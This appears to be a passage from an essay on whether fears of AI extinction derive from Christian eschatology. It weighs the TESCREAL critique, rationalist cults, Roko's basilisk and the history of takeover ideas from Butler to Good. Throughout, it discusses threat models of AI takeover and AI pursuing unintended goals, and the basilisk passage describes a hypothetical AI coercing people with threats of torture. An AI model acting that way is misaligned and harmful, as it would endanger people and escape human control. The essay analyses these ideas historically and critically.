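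Brennan repeated the main objection in comments to Religion News Service in 2026. They said that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to build a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around the sun. Yet they accepted some of Torres's picture of a family quarrel, saying that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, was harsher, calling the framework "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Torres replied that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't address Lazar's point about history.

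TESCREAL is still useful for showing who knew whom, who paid for what, and which assumptions these people tended to share. It doesn't establish that they had a common creed or that their ideas had a Christian origin, and the paper barely argues for the latter.

### The critique in newspapers and books

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in *The Economist* in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell starts with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Farrell thinks AI engineers have split into two opposed sects, one that worships progress and one that lives in terror of godlike forces. He has good material on the sect that worships progress. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 uses the words "we believe" 113 times and includes a list of patron saints. Farrell's material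 on the fearful sect is thinner, and mostly compares rationalists' long theoretical arguments to medieval disputes about angels.

Farrell explains the origin of both sects without appealing to religion. He calls them "accidental by-products of science fiction" and traces them to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who predicted superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. Vinge thought the result might be delightful or awful, so a source that both camps share already contained both hope and fear. This counts against Torres's sequence, in which the fear came late, although that sequence does describe Yudkowsky's own change of mind.

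*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a *New Statesman* article, offers evidence about one person's motives, which the others mostly lack. Gareth Watkins argues that Yudkowsky has been writing about death all along. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19, and Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy in which he refused any comfort about an afterlife. Following a Jewish custom of giving to charity after a death, he donated $1,800 to his own AI institute. Watkins also draws on the literary critic Frank Kermode, who held that people imagine great endings to give history the shape of a story.

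The eulogy probably helps explain why the subject matters so much to Yudkowsky, but it is poor evidence for a Christian origin. Yudkowsky is Jewish, and Watkins traces his early ideas to Vinge and a popular book about transhumanists. Kermode's impulse is supposed to be common to everyone, so it doesn't point to Christianity either. The dates don't fit very well, because Yudkowsky was already promoting the singularity in 2000. Since nearly everyone fears death while few people fear AI, the fear of death can't be the whole explanation. Watkins says he can't tell us whether AI will one day kill us all, and his account of Yudkowsky's grief doesn't help answer that.

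Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, reached a wider public with his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024). He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL ideologies are "incredibly religious" and more influential than most of the world's religions. He compared the feud between the two AI camps to skirmishes between denominations, and added that "they really want to convert us all". Epstein knows religious communities from the inside, so his impression deserves some weight. But the socialist parties of a century ago had the same features he mentions: confidence, factions and a wish to win people over.

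In the same interview, Torres put more weight on institutions, calling Anthropic "essentially an EA company". The article notes that many of its founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism. These ties are better evidence than a list of parallels because anyone can check them. But this evidence concerns effective altruism's influence and doesn't establish where effective altruists got their ideas about AI.

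*More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science journalist Adam Becker, also treats Silicon Valley's plans for the future as a promise of salvation. But much of his case against those plans is scientific and doesn't depend on the comparison with religion. For example, he asks whether people could live on Mars.

### Andreessen, Thiel and the Antichrist

Some of the people whom Torres and Farrell describe as religious make the same accusation against their opponents. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months before his manifesto, Andreessen described people who warn about AI risk as a millenarian apocalypse cult. He repeated the charge in April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky as an influence, but Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. According to Religion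 News Service, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and Torres accepts that description. Torres therefore places Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the same faith, while Andreessen sees a faith only on Yudkowsky's side. Torres and Andreessen can both point to real similarities to religion, but they draw opposite conclusions about policy, since Andreessen wants AI built faster and Torres supports a moratorium.

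Peter Thiel, another investor, is a Christian and uses Christian ideas literally rather than as an insult. He provided early funding for Yudkowsky's institute, and Gebru and Torres include him among the bundle's rich supporters. Watkins quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules before Christ returns. Thiel developed the idea in private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he expects a modern Antichrist to gain power by promising protection from catastrophe, and that he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

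Andreessen rejects calls for restraint because they sound like the book of Revelation, while Thiel rejects them because of what he finds in it. If resembling Christian eschatology counted against a view, it would count most against Thiel's, which draws on it openly. But many secular people share his worry that a powerful body set up to prevent disaster could become a tyranny. That worry needs an answer on its merits, and so does the fear of AI.

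The EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same kind of critique to the critics, arguing that almost everything Torres and Gebru say about millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if so, that wouldn't refute Torres and Gebru, just as their comparisons don't refute Yudkowsky.

### Do rationalists behave like a cult?

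"Cult" can also describe how a group treats its members, and there is better evidence about this. Read, in *The Zizians*, asks why so many cult-like groups have grown out of rationalism, and rationalists have asked the same thing. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, including the Zizians, a loose collection of vegan anarchist transhumanists linked to six violent deaths. At another, Leverage Research, some members came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals. Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional" and writes that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult. But in his early essays he seemed to promise that a small elite could learn to think better and shape humanity's future, and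 that attracted some people who wanted an authority to remake them. The groups that went wrong acted on unusual ideas that nobody outside had checked, and they tended to be isolated and to spend many hours discussing their own psychology.

None of this is evidence that the ideas came from Christianity. The Zizians argued from an obscure version of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and a third group, Black Lotus, built its metaphysics on a tabletop roleplaying game. Isolation and deference to a leader can ruin a group whatever its beliefs, and Brennan notes that an obsession with inner psychology is common among Bay Area groups that have nothing to do with rationalism. Fear of AI did play a part, though. Brennan writes that the enormous stakes can lead to grandiosity, and that people who expect extinction soon can struggle to care about anything else, even when they lack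 the skills to help. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that this fear gave them a story in which they mattered. Brennan's account is useful evidence about what a belief in imminent extinction can do to vulnerable people.

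## Which parallels with Christian eschatology hold, and which fail?

Kurzweil's singularity has a lot in common with Christian teaching about the end of the world. The argument that AI will kill everyone has much less in common with it, and most of what they share also appears in warnings about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their thesis is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*.

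Kurzweil's views need to be compared with Christian eschatology separately from Yudkowsky's. The two camps were once close enough that Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the name of MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2012, according to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange posted on LessWrong. But Yudkowsky was never Kurzweil's disciple, and Horgan calls him "no one's follower" in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

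Christians disagree about how literally to take the book of Revelation. Read fairly literally, it compares with the other two like this:

| Feature | Christian apocalyptic | Kurzweil's singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | God reveals it | Trend lines, above all in computing | Arguments and analogies |
| Imminence | Soon, at an hour nobody knows | By 2045 | Plausibly soon, with no date |
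| Inevitability | God has fixed it | A law of accelerating progress drives it | It happens only if somebody builds superintelligence |
| Moral judgement | God judges the living and the dead | None | None |
| A saved group | The faithful | People who live long enough to merge with machines | None |
| Paradise afterwards | A new heaven and a new earth | A life without death or scarcity | None; the universe is probably joyless |
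| What humans can do | Repent and endure | Speed it up and stay alive | Ban it by international agreement |
| What would refute it | Almost nothing | 2045 passes without it | Someone builds it by present methods and people survive |

A parallel between AI risk and Christian eschatology supports the religious-origins critique only if the shared feature is hard to find outside Christianity. Muslims and Zoroastrians also expect a resurrection and a judgement, so parallels with those beliefs suggest the influence of religion in general, though an American who borrowed them most likely met them in a Christian form. A feature that also appears in secular warnings, such as those about bird flu, isn't evidence of religious influence.

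### How they know, and when it will happen

In Revelation, John reports what heavenly beings showed him. A reader who doubts that he saw it has nothing else to check. Yudkowsky and Soares claim no special access to the future. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a reply to readers on their book's website, they write that the arguments matter, not anyone's bias towards optimism or pessimism.

Their critics answer that the arguments are thin. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains of "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies", and says that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction itself. Mechanize is an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so it has a stake in the dispute, but readers can check its complaint against the book. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also calls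 the central thesis unproven, and thinks it depends on how hard alignment (getting an AI to want what we want) is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Jesus taught in parables too, but so have many philosophers. Without the parables, readers could still accept or reject Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about capability, goals and control, whereas Revelation's message depends on its vision. Yudkowsky and Soares also include a longer story about how an AI might kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats this story as one possible path rather than a forecast, whereas John presents his beasts and trumpets as what will happen.

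The book's lack of hedging does make it sound like prophecy. Alexander explains in his *Book Review* that this is partly deliberate, because MIRI believes the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might respond to a blunt one. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have been blunt for similar reasons, so the tone is weak evidence about where the ideas came from.

On timing, Kurzweil gives a year, but Yudkowsky and Soares decline to. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that a bomb would be ready in six years. They also point out how badly forecasters have done. In 2021, forecasts on Metaculus put the first truly general AI in 2049. By 2022 the predicted date was 2037, and by 2023 it was 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares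 still urge haste, writing in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that "time is plausibly short".

Warning of an AI catastrophe without giving a date has a Christian precedent. In Mark's gospel, Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the angels. But anyone who knows of a danger and not when it will come would talk this way. Seismologists also refuse to date the next great earthquake, and they still tell people in Istanbul to strengthen their houses.

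The timing of fears about machines also matters, because it suggests that a Christian upbringing is not enough to make people see the end of the world in new technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks at the decades after about 1860, when trains, electric light and mass production rapidly changed city life. Popular writers often discussed progress but hardly ever a technological apocalypse. The nearest case was the "coal question", the worry that coal would run out. Yet churchgoing was far more common then than it is in Silicon Valley today.

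Kurzweil's closest parallel with Revelation is his belief that the future is inevitable, though he attributes this to his law of accelerating returns rather than to God's plan. Belief in an inevitable future is not unique to Christianity, since Muslims believe in a fixed Last Day and Marx believed history followed laws that did not depend on God.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that superintelligence is inevitable, but they are pessimistic about people's willingness to stop it. Similarly, a doctor may expect a patient to keep smoking but still believe that quitting would help. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that survival was unattainable. When an interviewer asked both men whether they expected a superintelligence to kill them personally, they answered "yeah" and "yup", according to an article that LeadingAge Ohio reposted.

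The Bible does contain a conditional warning like this. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will overthrow their city in forty days; they repent, and God spares it. Jonah is therefore a closer biblical parallel to Yudkowsky's warning than Revelation is. But the doctor's warning has the same form, so the resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky's warning has a religious origin.

### Judgement, salvation and paradise

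In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done, and the wicked go into a lake of fire. A misaligned superintelligence doesn't judge anyone, and kills AI researchers and people who have never used a computer alike. Yudkowsky and Soares do blame people, and call the competition between AI companies a "reckless suicide race". But the deaths they predict aren't a punishment, since people who objected to the race die too. Kurzweil doesn't describe a judgement either. The lack of a judgement counts heavily against both parallels, because the hope that God will put wrongs right is much of what consoled Revelation's first readers.

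The parallel with a saved group also fails, at least on the pessimists' side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a catastrophe that no one survives, including readers who accept its argument. A critic might say that rationalists see themselves as an elect because they understand what others don't. Some of them surely do enjoy that feeling, as do some epidemiologists, but understanding a danger wouldn't save either group from it.

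In Kurzweil’s account, people who are alive when the technology arrives need never die, which makes them something like the saved in Christianity. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes him taking hundreds of pills and supplements a day to live long enough to see it. But people qualify through good health rather than faith or virtue, which is a large change to the Christian idea.

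Kurzweil's paradise closely resembles the Christian one, and people inside the movement have noticed. One participant in the LessWrong exchange recalls a diary entry from 2005 that described dreams of a technological utopia as "a lot like religious stories of salvation", but more plausible. But nearly everyone wants eternal life, reunion with the dead and an end to suffering, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that Kurzweil's vision descends from Christianity.

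Yudkowsky and Soares also have hopes for the far future. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand it much better. In *Losing the Future*, they would like the galaxies to be "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". This gives some support to Torres's claim that people who fear AI share the optimists' dreams. But in Revelation the destruction of the old world clears the way for the new one, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think the good future can happen only if the catastrophe is avoided.

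They also say that this hope isn't important to the book's core argument. Torres's view supports this claim, because Torres fears extinction without sharing the hope.

### What people can do, and how they could be wrong

John's readers could repent and stay faithful under persecution, but they couldn't prevent or delay the end by passing a law. Soares, by contrast, proposes using law to prevent human extinction. In Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a podcast episode, he argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, and in Bateman and Soares (2025), another podcast, he says that the United States, China and other countries should act together. After the attack on Altman's house, Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", according to Religion News Service.

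This approach is modeled on arms control. It leaves the outcome to diplomats and inspectors, even if one thinks it unworkable or likely to give governments too much power. Kurzweil advises nearly the opposite, since he wants the technology to come sooner.

Critics have a stronger case when they ask what would prove the extinction argument wrong. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence by present methods and see whether humanity survives. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be left to record the result. Soares adds that we don't get retries, which rules out learning by trial and error. Therefore, no experiment that he would agree to run could refute the argument.

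Revelation is also hard to refute, because when an expected date passes, believers can decide that somebody miscalculated or recall that, according to the New Testament, a thousand years are like a day to God. Kurzweil deserves credit for committing himself to dates, but *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accuses him of finding ways to call his failed predictions "essentially correct".

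Still, other warnings about unprecedented disasters have the same defect. Nobody can test by experiment whether a full nuclear exchange would end civilisation, so researchers test parts of the claim, such as how much soot burning cities produce, how long it stays in the air, and what the cold does to wheat. Lawfare's open questions are the corresponding parts of the AI argument. If methods for controlling AI systems kept working as the systems became more capable, that ought to reduce confidence in its conclusion.

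Yudkowsky and Soares make this harder by separating "easy calls" from "hard calls" and offering to make only the easy ones. The distinction is reasonable, since a chess fan can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move. But the chess fan has seen thousands of such games, and nobody has seen a game against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares should have given readers more intermediate predictions, though many secular forecasters have the same flaw in their methods.

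### The end of a story, or the end of anyone to hear it

Moynihan, who wrote a 2020 book on the history of human extinction as an idea, thinks the idea is modern and distinct from apocalypse. He writes that "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". In an apocalypse, he argues, the moral order of the universe is completed because God gives people what they deserve and history turns out to have had a meaning. After extinction, by contrast, the physical universe carries on without the only creatures we know of that care about right and wrong, and it has no tendency of its own to bring about anything they valued.

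By this test, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the sky ten thousand years from now, with every star within ten thousand light years enclosed in machinery that collects its energy, and nobody who is happy about it. Their best guess is that a superintelligence wouldn't be conscious, because an efficient mind doesn't need to be. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than half, but say this is a guess.

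Their universe differs from Moynihan's in one respect, because something is still pursuing goals in it. In a parable by Soares, the winning AI fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. Watkins describes Yudkowsky's fear as a fear of a "techno-deity", which is understandable given the AI's scale, but this AI has very little in common with the God of Revelation, since it has never felt anything and destroys the world as a by-product of staging puppet shows.

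Moynihan doesn't think this settles the matter. Like the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, he believes religions leave behind expectations that tempt people to stretch sensible ideas too far. He now suspects he did this himself in the conclusion of his book, where he considered whether intellect might finally triumph over nature.

### Perfection, omnipotence and a last answer

Moynihan calls the ordinary comparison with the apocalypse "trite", since many cultures have such patterns, and looks for a more specifically Christian parallel. He finds it in the belief that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or near, and that reaching it may end everything human.

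Moynihan begins his history of this belief with the Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, which is related to *telos*, an end, and to a word for dying. Sanskrit *nirvana* and Arabic *fana* also link spiritual perfection with extinction. The Neoplatonists, late ancient followers of Plato, held that a soul becomes perfect by losing whatever makes it a separate thing. Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers then applied this pattern to all of history, from Genesis to the Last Day. Moynihan's modern example is the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that technology was creating a planetary mind and that its completion would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

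Some people in AI do talk like this. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. They also repeat a *New York Times* account of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, calling Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Moynihan's parallel fits people with these views well, and it captures something that the jokes about the Rapture miss.

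This parallel fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly. They don't regard a misaligned superintelligence as the perfection of anything, and their argument requires only that it be capable enough to defeat humanity. Moynihan replies that the reaction against this kind of ending is also old. He finds a split throughout European history between people who want to hurry towards perfection and people wary of it, and he sees the dispute between AI's accelerators and AI's critics as a repetition of that split.

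His examples are weaker than that suggests. His example of the wary is Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. But Gregory is best known for teaching that growth in virtue has no limit, which is different from fearing extinction. His example of the impatient is the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval mystics who supposedly put themselves above morality in order to become divine. Most of what we know about them comes from the inquisitors who prosecuted them, and historians doubt that they were ever an organised sect. In any case, every large change has supporters and opponents.

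Moynihan's comparison with medieval arguments about God's power is more interesting. Some Muslim and Christian theologians objected to the idea that God had to make a rational, orderly world, because it limited his freedom. They distinguished his absolute power, meaning what he could do, from his ordered power, meaning what he has chosen to do. By the time of William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan, this had produced a disturbing picture of God as an agent who could manipulate any matter or mind and whom no human standard could bind. Moynihan compares this agent to the paperclip machine, absolute power to unaligned AI, and ordered power to aligned AI.

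The theologians and the AI theorists face a similar problem, which is how to reason about an agent far stronger than yourself when you can't assume that it shares your morals. But absolute and ordered power are two ways of describing one God, whom the theologians trusted to keep his promises, while an aligned and an unaligned AI are two different machines. A superintelligence also isn't omnipotent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the damage would be confined to the part of the universe that Earth can reach at the speed of light. Moynihan doesn't show that anyone who works on alignment got the problem from Ockham, and chess players and generals have also had to think about stronger opponents.

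Moynihan also thinks some people expect an aligned AI to bring history to a close. In their view, it would know everything, settle every disagreement and give humanity the best possible answers, which we could then lock in forever. He compares this to the happy standstill of the Christian millennium, but his objection doesn't depend on the comparison. He would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved" because people's values change as they learn, so a machine fixed to our present values would preserve our mistakes.

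Yudkowsky and Soares say nearly the same thing. They call a civilisation locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian", and admit that they don't know what a good future should look like. Moynihan's criticism does apply to them on a related point. He argues that the wish to fill the universe with conscious life echoes an old religious belief that a full universe is better than an empty one, and their hope for galaxies of people having fun fits that description. But this belief isn't specifically Christian, since Plato had already argued in the *Timaeus* that a complete world must contain every kind of living thing.

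### Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager

Critics who argue that rationalists have reinvented religion often cite Roko's basilisk. In 2010 (Epstein gives the year as 2011), a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to exist as early as possible, because more people die the longer it is delayed. To pressure people into building it sooner, it decides to torture everyone who knew that it might exist and didn't help. It tortures simulated copies of those who have already died, so the threat frightens only people who agree with Moravec that a copy of your mind is you. Epstein calls this "AI hell".

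The argument resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that you should live as a believer even if God is unlikely to exist. If *p* is the chance that God exists and the reward is infinite happiness, *p* times infinity is still infinite, however small *p* is, and it outweighs the finite cost of a pious life. (Pascal relied on heaven here. Popular versions add hell.) In Roko's version, let *q* be the chance that the machine will exist and punish you for refusing, *H* the harm it would do you, and *c* the cost of helping. You should help if

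> *q* × *H* > *c*

and since *H* can be as large as you like, *q* can be tiny.

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager also applies here. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Likewise, someone can answer the idea of a machine that tortures people who didn't help by imagining another that tortures people who did.

Unlike Pascal's God, who exists or doesn't regardless of how anyone bets, the basilisk also needs a reason to carry out its threat. Once it exists, torturing people would use up resources and couldn't make anyone build it sooner. On an ordinary view of rational choice, it wouldn't carry out the threat, so *q* is close to zero.

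Roko tried to get round this with an unusual kind of decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor sets out two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Once the boxes are on the table, taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory on which you should take only the closed box. You choose as if you were deciding the outcome of the reasoning the predictor has already modelled, so you can, in a sense, affect what it predicted.

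Roko put the future machine in the place of the chooser in Newcomb's problem and present-day people in the place of the predictor. If we can foresee that the machine will be the kind that punishes, our fear makes us build it sooner, so the machine gains from being that kind. Suppose it gains *g* if people give in and loses *k* by punishing. A policy of punishing then yields *g* − *k* if people give in and −*k* if they don't, so someone who firmly ignores the threat gives the machine no reason to make it. Newcomb's problem also depends on a highly accurate predictor, and a person reading a web forum can't predict a superintelligence's policies with anything like that accuracy.

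Most rationalists rejected the argument, for reasons like these. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. Epstein quotes him as saying that it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Yudkowsky later explained that he hadn't thought the argument was correct, but that someone who believes they have found a harmful idea shouldn't publish it. Epstein nevertheless treats the basilisk as a larger and more influential community of belief than Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered to worship an AI Godhead. Epstein names no one who serves the basilisk, while Levandowski claimed a couple of thousand followers for his church in 2023.

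The episode shows that a group of atheists could frighten themselves with something very like hell, but it provides almost no evidence about the extinction argument. The basilisk is a benevolent machine that wants people to build it faster, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe an indifferent machine and want people not to build it. The basilisk also depends on timeless decision theory, which none of their premises about capability, goals or control requires.

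Some critics say that the extinction argument is itself a Pascal's wager, a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They write that they think superintelligence will very probably kill everyone on the current course, and that they aren't warning about a "fringe risk" to be on the safe side. They may be badly wrong about the probability, but their argument still differs from Pascal's wager because it doesn't rely on the probability being tiny.

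### Christians who deny the kinship

Many Christians dislike the comparison as much as rationalists do. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* quotes Wesley J. Smith, a Christian writer who argues that transhumanism and Christianity have contradictory first principles. Transhumanists think people can achieve immortality for themselves, whereas Christians, as Smith puts it, look to "the mercy of a loving God" for eternal salvation. He adds that transhumanism is utopian, while Christianity is realistic about a fallen world. Christians also commonly object that God made human bodies and called his creation good, so escaping from the body into a computer would reject that gift.

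Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, disagrees. When Epstein asked him about the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity, he said, "In my mind they're the same thing." This view is easier for Cannon to hold than it would be for a Catholic or a Baptist, because Mormons teach that human beings can become like God, a doctrine most other churches regard as a serious error.

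Smith's argument answers whether a Christian may be a transhumanist, but not whether transhumanism came from Christianity, since a belief can contradict its source. Mind Matters itself agrees that the transhumanist dream has religious roots of a sort, but denies that orthodox Christians should trust it. Church history has many such cases. Pelagius, a monk of the fourth and fifth centuries, taught that people could live without sin by their own effort. Augustine opposed him over grace, and the Church condemned his teaching, but that doesn't mean it came from outside Christianity.

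So a heresy counts as descent only because the heretic's connection to the church is documented. Pelagius read the same scriptures as Augustine and argued with him about what they meant. A Buddhist whose beliefs don't involve grace isn't a Pelagian. Teilhard was an ordained Jesuit, so one could fairly call his planetary mind a Christian heresy. To say the same of Kurzweil, someone would have to show his connection to the church. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast a world in which nobody is saved by grace or by works, and it is hard to say which Christian doctrine that would be a heresy about.

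## Where did the main ideas about AI risk come from?

The ideas behind AI risk can be traced through written sources, as Pelagius's heresy can. Most came from engineers, statisticians, economists and science fiction writers. Far fewer came from a church, though those exceptions matter.

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of these ideas from 1863 to 1993. He was then running the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, so he was writing his own side's history. The timeline shows who published an idea first, but later writers may have got it elsewhere. When a reader questioned the post's value, Muehlhauser replied that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently. The second reason matters for the religious-origins critique because a single tradition is unlikely to explain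 an idea that people keep reaching from different starting points.

### Machines that replace us

The timeline starts with Samuel Butler. According to Taylor and Dorin, he arrived in New Zealand in 1859, soon read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and began writing letters about it to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* printed his "Darwin Among the Machines" under the name Cellarius. In it, Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and recommended destroying every machine.

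It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, since two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs for human beings. The argument in the letter comes from Darwin, whose theory Butler was trying to think through. A critic could still point to Butler's religious background as an influence, since he was a clergyman's son and a bishop's grandson, and had emigrated after deciding against a career in the Church.

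Alan Turing took the idea from Butler, whom he cited in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He was arguing against the common claim that a machine can't think for you. He said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He gave his own reasons for this, which were that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He treated religion as an obstacle, expecting fierce opposition to such machines unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo.

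### Machines that do exactly what you said

The worry that a machine will pursue the goal you gave it rather than the one you meant has two early sources that seem independent.

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots follow a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they forbid people to do anything dangerous or interesting. They lobotomise people who resist. Williamson later said the story came out of the mood just after Hiroshima, when people had begun to suspect that well-meant inventions could turn out disastrously.

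Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the point as an engineer, with a real machine as an example. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned from experience until it could beat him. In a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, which *Science* published the next year, Wiener warned that such machines might act too fast for us to correct them. He said we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples, very similar to the paperclip machine, was a bottle factory with orders to maximise production, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he thought to stop it.

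Samuel wrote a rebuttal for the same journal, insisting that "a machine is not a genie". He chose the word because Wiener had drawn on folklore: the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, a story about a monkey's paw that grants wishes cruelly, and the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Journalists drew on such stories too. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein and the androids of the science fiction magazines. Goethe's ballad made the apprentice's story famous, but it goes back to Lucian, a second-century pagan satirist who made fun of Christians.

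Wiener's last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), is about where cybernetics touches on religion. In it, he connects the evaluation of human purposes with "the whole normative side of religion". But he had already published the argument about literal-minded machines, which doesn't use these religious ideas.

There is stronger evidence that Wiener influenced Stuart Russell than that he influenced the rationalists. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has repeatedly quoted Wiener's sentence about purposes and builds much of his case on it. Muehlhauser, who headed Yudkowsky's institute, left Wiener out of his 2012 timeline and credited Williamson, so the rationalists probably hadn't learned the idea from Wiener. Yudkowsky's best-known early essay on the problem, from 2007, is about genies and wishes, so he may have started from the same folklore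 as Wiener.

### The intelligence explosion

John von Neumann, who helped design the atomic bomb and the modern computer, wanted to know whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Machines ordinarily make things simpler than themselves, as a car factory does. But in lectures from 1948 and 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann argued that machines above a "critical size" could build machines more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive".

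The idea of a "critical size" comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium below a certain size and grows in a lump above it. Turing used the same comparison in 1950, when he asked whether a mind could be like an atomic pile, so that one idea put into it would set off many more. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, also used the idea at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture written up for IBM. Most of the lecture is about neurons and the perceptron, an early neural network. Good wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that the result would be either Utopia "or … the extermination of the human race". He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared "the critical size", after which there would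 suddenly be a great many excellent ones.

Good's famous statement of the idea of an intelligence explosion appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, but Muehlhauser dates the idea to Good's 1959 lecture. When Good describes the explosion in that lecture, he cites a book review he had published in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcast. Since Good and Turing were friends, it may be impossible to say who influenced whom. The 1959 lecture mentions both Utopia and extermination, so the fear did not depend on believers in a technological paradise first becoming disappointed, contrary to what Torres's account of its origin implies.

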